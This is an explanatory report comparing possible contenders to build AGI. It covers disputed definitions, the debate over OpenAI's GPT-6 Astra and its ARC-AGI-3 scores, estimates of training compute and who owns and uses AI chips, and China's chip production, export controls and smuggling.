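# Who could be first to develop AGI: states, companies and non-state groups compared by technological capacity

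## What "first to AGI" means, and who has been counted as a candidate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Older AI systems were narrow. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could do almost nothing else. A general system could move between writing software, drafting contracts and planning experiments, as a capable person does. Several companies, including OpenAI, have made AGI a stated goal, and people who study the subject often speak of a race to build it. Who could win depends on each contender's chips, electricity, researchers and methods. It also depends on what counts as AGI and as being first, and people in the field disagree about both.

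### Models, training and compute

A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces text, computer code or actions. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights start out random. Software then feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. This first large run is followed by post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a human judge scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

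A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, not the state where that organisation has its offices. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which is the number of chips times the operations each chip actually performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. In a hypothetical run, 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second would perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

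Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips to run it can use the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. So an actor can have a very capable model without having had the means to build it.

### Definitions of AGI

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no test for AGI is generally accepted. Proposed tests go back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and many more have followed.

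Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure and which humans they use for comparison. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzle-like tests for AI, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A second definition, which Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes as widely cited, requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Henry and Shattuck, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, set a higher bar by requiring a model that at least equals human experts across a broad range of tasks and can also improve itself. A system could plausibly satisfy one of these definitions and fail another, for example if it did expert work in many fields but needed far more practice than a person to learn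 a new one.

Two statements by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, show how much the choice of definition can change the date of AGI. In March 2026 the podcast host Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI by that measure had already arrived, and added that the company would not have to stay that valuable. Few AI researchers accept the measure, Fortune (2026) reported, because it is narrower than the usual ones. In September Huang declared AGI again, this time naming one OpenAI model and leaving out the billion-dollar company, which Roytburg notes was still hypothetical. By his March answer AGI existed before that model came out, whereas by his September answer OpenAI reached it first, that month. By stricter definitions, nobody has reached AGI yet.

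### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that users could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes a later post in which Brockman wrote that the era of AGI was beginning and left readers to decide whether to credit Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

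Much of the argument was about a single test, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, infer the goal and the rules, and plan. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and humans can solve every game. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%.

ARC Prize published that score and a second one, 62.7%, using two different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The Standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, is the same for every developer's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9%, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With this harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median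 human on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world, and ARC Prize also thinks a real AGI should solve them on the Standard harness. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The harness seems the weaker reason for doubt, since a human player also keeps a train of thought from one move to the next. The narrowness of the games is a better reason, because a system can excel at small deterministic puzzles and still fail at work where nobody has set the goal in advance.

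Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's claims, objected more broadly that Huang had offered no evidence or definition and seemed to be trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus has his own test, a list of ten tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. The two men would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. According to Business Today, Marcus credited Astra with one or two. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, argues that the test asks too much because several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. That criticism is fair for the screenplay at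 least, since very few well-educated adults could write one that good.

OpenAI's figures for Astra are uneven. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, so a low score may only mean that the test is hard. Still, these results hardly support the claim that Astra matches skilled people across most cognitive work. The mathematics score is also hard to reconcile with the opposite claim, that Astra is merely mimicking. The reasonable reading is that nobody has established that AGI exists, but OpenAI has a better case for the label than anyone had a year earlier.

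### Three senses of "first"

Even with an agreed definition of AGI, "first" could refer to the developer that first trained such a system, whoever first announced it, or the first state to control one. These can be three different parties, and the dates can be far apart.

Outsiders learn of a trained system only when its developer chooses to disclose it. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and it still awaited independent checking when the AGI Society wrote about it on 10 September. So while the public was arguing over whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI already had a stronger model that the public could not test. Safety testing also widens the gap between what a developer has and what the public can use. Axios reported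 that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to add more of it.

Anyone can announce AGI, whatever their technical capability. Huang announced it for a product that Nvidia sold the chips for but did not build, and Marcus asked whether he had a financial motive. In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish pioneer of AI research, called OpenAI's statements a marketing strategy to attract venture capital. A motive does not make a claim false, but it does make the date of the first announcement poor evidence of the date of the first system. The announcement could also come later than the system, since a developer that feared regulation or theft might prefer to say nothing.

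Control by a state is different again, because governments do not pay for most of this work. Henry and Shattuck, in their summary of an October 2025 conference at the University of Pennsylvania, report that private laboratories, chipmakers, utilities and cloud companies are making the multi-hundred-billion-dollar investments. A government would then control AGI through its legal power over a company on its territory. How much power it should have was still being debated at the end of 2026. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports a preliminary outline for a law from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. He proposed that authorities should be able to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds. He also wanted compulsory risk assessments of models that a developer keeps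 to itself, and a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer uses a much more capable model to build the next one. A state with such powers could block an AGI even if it lacked the engineers to build one.

Participants at the Pennsylvania conference criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined, with shifting timelines and no clear idea of what victory would be. Henry and Shattuck report the view that AGI will probably emerge gradually. If so, historians may never agree on a date, and two developers a few months apart could both claim to be first. It would still make sense to ask who is able to train such a system, and technological capacity bears much more directly on that question than on who announces AGI first.

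### How researchers once listed the candidates

Before the present generation of models, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, made the most systematic attempt to list the contenders. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects in 30 countries, most of them in universities or companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 in 37 countries.

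Most of that increase came from a wider search. The 2020 survey added two databases, Crunchbase for start-ups and GitHub for software, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. Applying the wider search to 2017 raised that year's count from 45 projects to 70. The field had therefore grown by only two projects, to 72, with 57 active in both years.

They searched the field's journal and conference proceedings, ran keyword searches and followed the leads, relying on projects' own descriptions. They then classified each project by seven attributes: type of institution, open-source code, military connections, country, goals, engagement with safety, and size. About half of the 72 projects were in private companies, and universities were the next most common setting. Almost half were in the United States, and most were in the United States or an allied country. Five were in China.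 Twenty were multinational, and six of those worked in both China and the United States. Nine had military connections that the team could identify, mostly through funding for basic research. The team found no large government project and inferred that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage at the time.

That inference deserves some caution because Fitzgerald and colleagues used only openly published information and searched mainly in English. They describe their total as a lower bound. A classified programme would not show up in their search, and a Chinese one that published only in Chinese might not either. They also concede that deciding what counts as an AGI project takes judgement, so another team could have drawn up a different list.

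A bigger difficulty in judging who could be first is that the surveys counted projects without measuring what they could do. Baum and his co-authors wanted to inform ethics and policy rather than compare capacity, and one reason they counted projects was a theoretical result that racing becomes more dangerous as the number of competitors rises. They say that capacity matters more than size, and that it depends on talent, funding, computing power, management and the soundness of the technical approach, most of which projects do not disclose. They therefore used staff numbers as a rough proxy and warned that it might mislead.

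Of the four largest projects of 2020, DeepMind and OpenAI led to today's AI frontier, while two brain-research projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, did not. The 2020 list could not include Anthropic, which started in 2021, but by September 2026 every rival model in OpenAI's comparison table for Astra came from either Anthropic or Google, DeepMind's owner.

The surveys also relied on the outdated assumption that AGI might come from anywhere able to attract enough research talent and "assemble modest computing resources", as Fitzgerald and colleagues put it in 2020. On that assumption, a start-up with a dozen people and a good idea would be a real contender, and counting projects would be a sensible first measure of the field. But OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at one site in Texas. Only a few organisations can assemble comparable hardware,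 and most of the 72 projects would not make a list that required it.

### States, companies and rogue actors

In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) instead divide the contenders in a race to develop the first AGI into state, corporate and rogue actors. They expect that states would want AGI for the advantage it would give them over other states. Companies want it for commercial ends, and in 2018 Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy already saw industry as "the face of AI research". Rogue actors are individuals or groups with no national or corporate agenda, who might build a system at home without any regulator knowing. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy grant that such people may lack the resources, but think it unwise to presume that the obstacles are insurmountable.

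The division is useful because each kind of actor gets its resources differently. A state can tax and compel, a company has to persuade investors and customers, and a rogue group is limited to what it can buy, borrow or steal. But the categories are imprecise. Universities, the second-largest group in the 2020 survey, don't clearly fit any of them. A company can hold military contracts and is subject to the law of the country it works in, so the line between corporate and state actors depends on how far the government chooses to intervene. "Rogue" covers both a terrorist cell and a group of volunteers who publish everything they do. Their intentions differ greatly, but neither has a treasury or a large customer base to pay for chips.

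## How much computing power a frontier system needs, and who owns it

Nobody knows how much compute AGI would take. The best guide is the amount that goes into today's frontier models, since a contender that cannot match it would need a much more efficient method than the leaders have.

### Why capability has risen with compute

The compute for the first training run depends mainly on how many weights the model has and how much text it reads. A common rule of thumb is

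training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. By this rule, a model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

A model with more weights can capture finer patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that each tenfold increase in compute cuts a language model's prediction error by roughly the same proportion. Developers can therefore measure this trend on small models and forecast how well a much larger one will predict text before paying to train it. Models that predict text better have mostly done better work too, probably because continuing a proof or a program correctly often requires following its logic, though better prediction doesn't guarantee better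 work. Developers have since found that they can also use more compute to make models more capable by running reinforcement learning for longer and by letting the finished model reason at length before it answers.

Compute is still only a rough guide for ranking developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. The report attributes this to careful pruning and curation. This does not show that compute has stopped mattering, because a small model can match a large one on some tests and fall behind on others.

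### Where the compute goes

Post-training's share of computing power is growing quickly relative to the first run's. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, estimates that post-training's share at OpenAI and Anthropic is rising from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power because the model has to produce many complete attempts at each task, and each attempt at a long programming job can involve a lot of text.

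Developers also run experiments, training smaller models to compare data, designs and settings before a large run. They need chips for inference too, which means running finished models for customers. Much of what outsiders know about how developers divide their compute comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference, for around a billion users, and research and development. In 2024, research and development took a larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch sees the same pattern at other developers.

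A newcomer with only enough chips for one final training run would be badly placed, because it would lack the computing power for the experiments needed to work out how to do the run. Inference takes up a large share of developers' chips, but customers pay for those chips, and a developer that thought it was close to AGI could move some of them to research, though it would lose revenue.

### A worked training run

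As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for the closed models of 2026, whose developers don't release the weights. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You writes that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. Until then, training compute had been growing four to five times a year. If that growth continued for a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run of mid-2026 took 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but this is an extrapolation that nobody outside the companies can check.

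Grok 4's total is easier to grasp as a number of chips running for a number of days. The example here is illustrative and does not describe how xAI ran the training. It uses Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 that can perform at most about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs fall well short of that peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so the example assumes 40% of it.

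- One H100 sustains 0.4 × 0.99 × 10^15 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
- 100,000 of them sustain 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
- 5 × 10^26 FLOP then takes about 1.26 × 10^7 seconds, or 146 days.

With 1,000 chips, the same run would take about 40 years. Either way, it uses about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $0.7 billion at $2 an hour. The price of a chip-hour reportedly rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 (You), and the same rise from $2 would increase the cost to $0.9 billion.

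These sums cover a single run that works the first time. Failed runs, experiments and staff are extra, and together they cost far more than the run. Media reports that You cites put OpenAI's 2025 spending on cloud compute at $16 billion, more than 20 times the cost of the worked example. Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. An actor with $0.7 billion and the necessary expertise could perhaps repeat a 2025 run, but keeping up with the leaders in 2026 costs tens of billions a year.

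### Owning, renting and hosting chips

Who owns the chips, who uses them and where they are all matter a good deal for who could be first. A developer can rent chips from a cloud company instead of buying them, and OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses. The chips may also be in a different country from the company that owns or rents them. An American company's data centre may be abroad, for example, within reach of another government.

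Epoch AI keeps separate datasets on who owns AI chips, who uses them and where they are, and figures from different datasets are not interchangeable. All of them measure computing power in H100-equivalents. To convert a chip, Epoch divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

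H100-equivalents are a convenient but crude unit, because a chip's usefulness depends on its memory, its software and its links to other chips as well as its peak speed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the year, while capacity grew 4.6-fold for running agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. A fleet's total in H100-equivalents could therefore misstate its capacity for some kinds of work by a large factor.

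### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, or a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of that came from chips Google designs for itself. Meta owned about 10% of the world's total.

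All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of world compute, and their share has been falling. Each of the top American hyperscalers owned more, and Oracle probably owned about as much. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025 and somewhat less before. Nvidia chips account for a little over 60% of world compute, so Oracle's share is roughly 4–5%. The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips, as Epoch's does.

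No public register of chips exists, so Epoch starts from chipmakers' sales. Nvidia has said repeatedly that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment. After this check, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from about 11% to 13%, because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom. Epoch uses a simpler method for most other makers, assigning Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and all of Huawei's to China. It then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median.

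The method has several weaknesses:

- A sizeable minority of chips end up in a category called "Other", whose owners Epoch cannot break down.
- Nvidia and the other makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so some chips in the totals are not yet running.
- Outside investors partly own some of the data centres that Epoch assigns to technology companies.
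- Google's chips may no longer all belong to Google, since Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them in 2026.

None of these could plausibly overturn a lead of 71% to 5%. They matter more for the order of the hyperscalers among themselves.

A bigger problem is that Epoch's company shares stop at the end of 2025, because it had not finalised the first quarter of 2026 when it calculated them. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and You expected similar growth in 2026. If he is right, about two-thirds of the compute at the end of 2026 is newer than the ownership figures. The hyperscalers have kept buying. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that the same five companies had $230 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, although that sum includes much besides chips.

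### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records can show this because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and then cross a border, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same article reports that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. An earlier Epoch AI count, based on known clusters of chips rather than on trade, put about three-quarters of cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China in May 2025. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement on the American share makes that estimate more credible.

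China looks stronger when measured by its number of facilities or chips than by its total computing power. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University report in which American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. But the hubs vary greatly in size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the world's largest. China also has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, 何 reports, because more of its chips are weaker models.

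Chinese companies' 5% and China's 10% come from different datasets, and smuggled chips may explain part of the gap. A third estimate also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds these to legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague separately estimated how much computing power Chinese models need for training and use, and reached nearly the same number. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only to within an order of magnitude because foreign rentals and smuggling are hard to observe.

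If the 2.8 million figure is right, China has about 1.6 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but that total is divided among all Chinese developers and other users of AI chips. Any single Chinese company is therefore far behind OpenAI in compute, though in theory the government could close most of that gap by giving one developer most of the country's chips. Even the roughly one million chips that Chinese companies own outright could finish the worked example in about 15 days at the same efficiency. China clearly has enough compute for a run of Grok 4's size. The shortage does more to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how large their next training runs can be.

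Training compute is at least as concentrated as chips. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of the models in an Epoch database by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The total includes only models with a published estimate, so the largest American runs of 2026 are probably missing.

### Who uses them

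The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. Epoch's figures for users of computing power are the most relevant to a race between developers, but the least certain. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
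| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, plus rented chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the three largest because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converted these capacities into chips and estimated an increase of about 17 times in two years. Anthropic's figure relies partly on a rival's guess in an internal OpenAI memo, but Anthropic's reported spending and the known size of its largest site are consistent with it. For Google and Meta, Epoch had to judge how each company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its advertising, search and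 cloud customers. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

The table doesn't include Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that its researchers started with the American industry because they know it better, though they believe the five developers listed had the most compute of any.

OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were about 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about the world total. Makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million, which would make OpenAI's share roughly 10%. The five developers together probably used less than half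 of the total. Much of the rest probably runs recommendation systems, image and video models, and smaller developers' products.

Google owns about three times as much compute as OpenAI uses, but DeepMind may have had less than OpenAI, because Google rents about half of its AI compute to cloud customers or uses it to serve them. Google could redirect some of that to DeepMind if it thought AGI was close, though it would have to turn away paying customers or break contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reserve and depend for compute on companies that in several cases compete with them. But renting has let them grow faster than if they had built everything themselves.

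Compute can also change hands quickly through rental, so a table like the one above can be out of date within months. In 2026 Anthropic, which ranks third by compute, agreed to rent capacity from its competitor xAI, which ranks fifth. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for the two together, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

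OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's compute has been growing. In an illustration by You, the two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80% within five. Well before then, they could no longer grow much by taking chips from other users, so their growth would depend on how many new chips the world can make and power.

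## Who can add more: chips, export controls and electricity

AI chips are made through a supply chain of firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Companies that are allowed to buy the chips need only pay for them and wait for delivery. Export controls bar Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so China has to rebuild the supply chain at home or get around the controls. The time a newcomer would need to replace each step therefore matters mostly for China.

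### From design to data centre

Nvidia and Google design AI chips and pay others to manufacture them. Design is the easiest step to copy, and Huawei, Amazon and several Chinese start-ups have learned it within a few years. Good software for programming the chips takes longer to develop. Nvidia has been improving its software, CUDA, since 2007, and Epoch AI judges Huawei's equivalent, CANN, to be years behind.

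The next step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. China can't buy them, so its manufacturers use older machines and build up each fine layer in several exposures, which slows production and spoils more chips. Kyle Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine but that commercial use was probably years away. Epoch AI doesn't expect usable Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

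TSMC of Taiwan makes the processors for both Nvidia and Google. Its process for Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, fits 113 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's process to stay about twice as dense through 2030. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the share of SMIC's chips that work below 50%, against 90% at TSMC for the same generation of chip, though SMIC may have improved since. Even if SMIC could buy the same chipmaking machines as TSMC, it would not catch up at once, since Intel and Samsung can buy them and still trail TSMC.

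Each processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, began making it in quantity only in 2026. In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum predicts that China will be self-sufficient in the latest type by 2028.

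Packaging joins processors and memory on a common base with thousands of fine wires. TSMC also leads in packaging, and plans packages about two and a half times as large in 2028 as in 2026. Huawei has promised to quadruple the performance of its Ascend chips between 2026 and late 2028, but SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package.

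Huawei is closest to Nvidia in networking. Nvidia's fastest network links 72 chips. Huawei already sells a system that links 384 and planned one with 8,192 for the end of 2026. In the larger system, distant chips share links that can become congested, so its real speed depends on software that keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge it.

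### What China can make

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and Nvidia. The price of the Huawei chip is an assumption, since no official one exists.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second, flagship chip | 2 × 10^15 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 × 10^15 (B300) |
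| Price of that chip | about $20,000 | about $40,000 |

Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and much of it depends on foreign parts that Huawei can't easily replace. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use HBM left over from this stockpile or smuggled in. Half use a slower kind of memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The stockpile should run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make the equivalent of around a million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

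Chan instead called manufacturing capacity China's main bottleneck. Both views could be right if the bottleneck is changing. Chinese manufacturers were aiming for a fivefold increase in advanced chips within one to two years, and if they come close, they will not have enough memory for the processors they make. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 memory will be a smaller problem and the weakness of each chip a larger one.

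Futurum is more hopeful about Chinese AI chips and expects the country to be self-sufficient in 2027 or 2028. However, its figures for Huawei look too high. It puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of about $19 billion a year, whereas Huawei expected $12 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. China could also be self-sufficient and still have far fewer chips than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where China has 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Nvidia should make close to 100 million in 2028.

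Comparing only Huawei and Nvidia leaves out other chipmakers in both countries. Huawei made about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China in 2025, so China's total output may be closer to 8% of Nvidia's. But Google's and Amazon's own chips add substantially to the American total.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has also had trouble training on Chinese chips. When it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of the new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reported. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but they would supply only about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them. However, according to Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and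 China's AI Hardware Claims*, the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, the software for Chinese chips no longer rules out large training runs, though it probably still wastes much of the hardware's speed.

### Legal imports

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, an older chip that calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps these sales at half the number that American customers receive and requires sellers to send every shipment through an independent laboratory in the United States.

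For months Nvidia shipped almost no H200 chips to China. Tom's Hardware explained that Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for operations abroad. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing approved the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong is outside the mainland but counts as China under American export rules, which may be why so many of the chips ended up there.

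Kessler's description was soon out of date. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. At an assumed $30,000 each, the quarter's sales come to about 80,000 chips.

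On 17 November Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned that month, said the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reported that American officials had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by then, roughly equal to Huawei's output for 2026. Alibaba alone had asked for about 950,000 and received permission for 75,000, which suggests that Chinese developers would grow much faster if they could buy freely.

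### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute. About 480,000 of the H100-equivalents arrived in 2025, and many of the chips smuggled that year were Nvidia Blackwells, which are better than any chips China can make or legally import.

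The researchers estimated the smuggled total in two ways and combined the results. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these are from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. The researchers lowered the figure to allow for possible errors in the allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Their second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave a median of 700,000.

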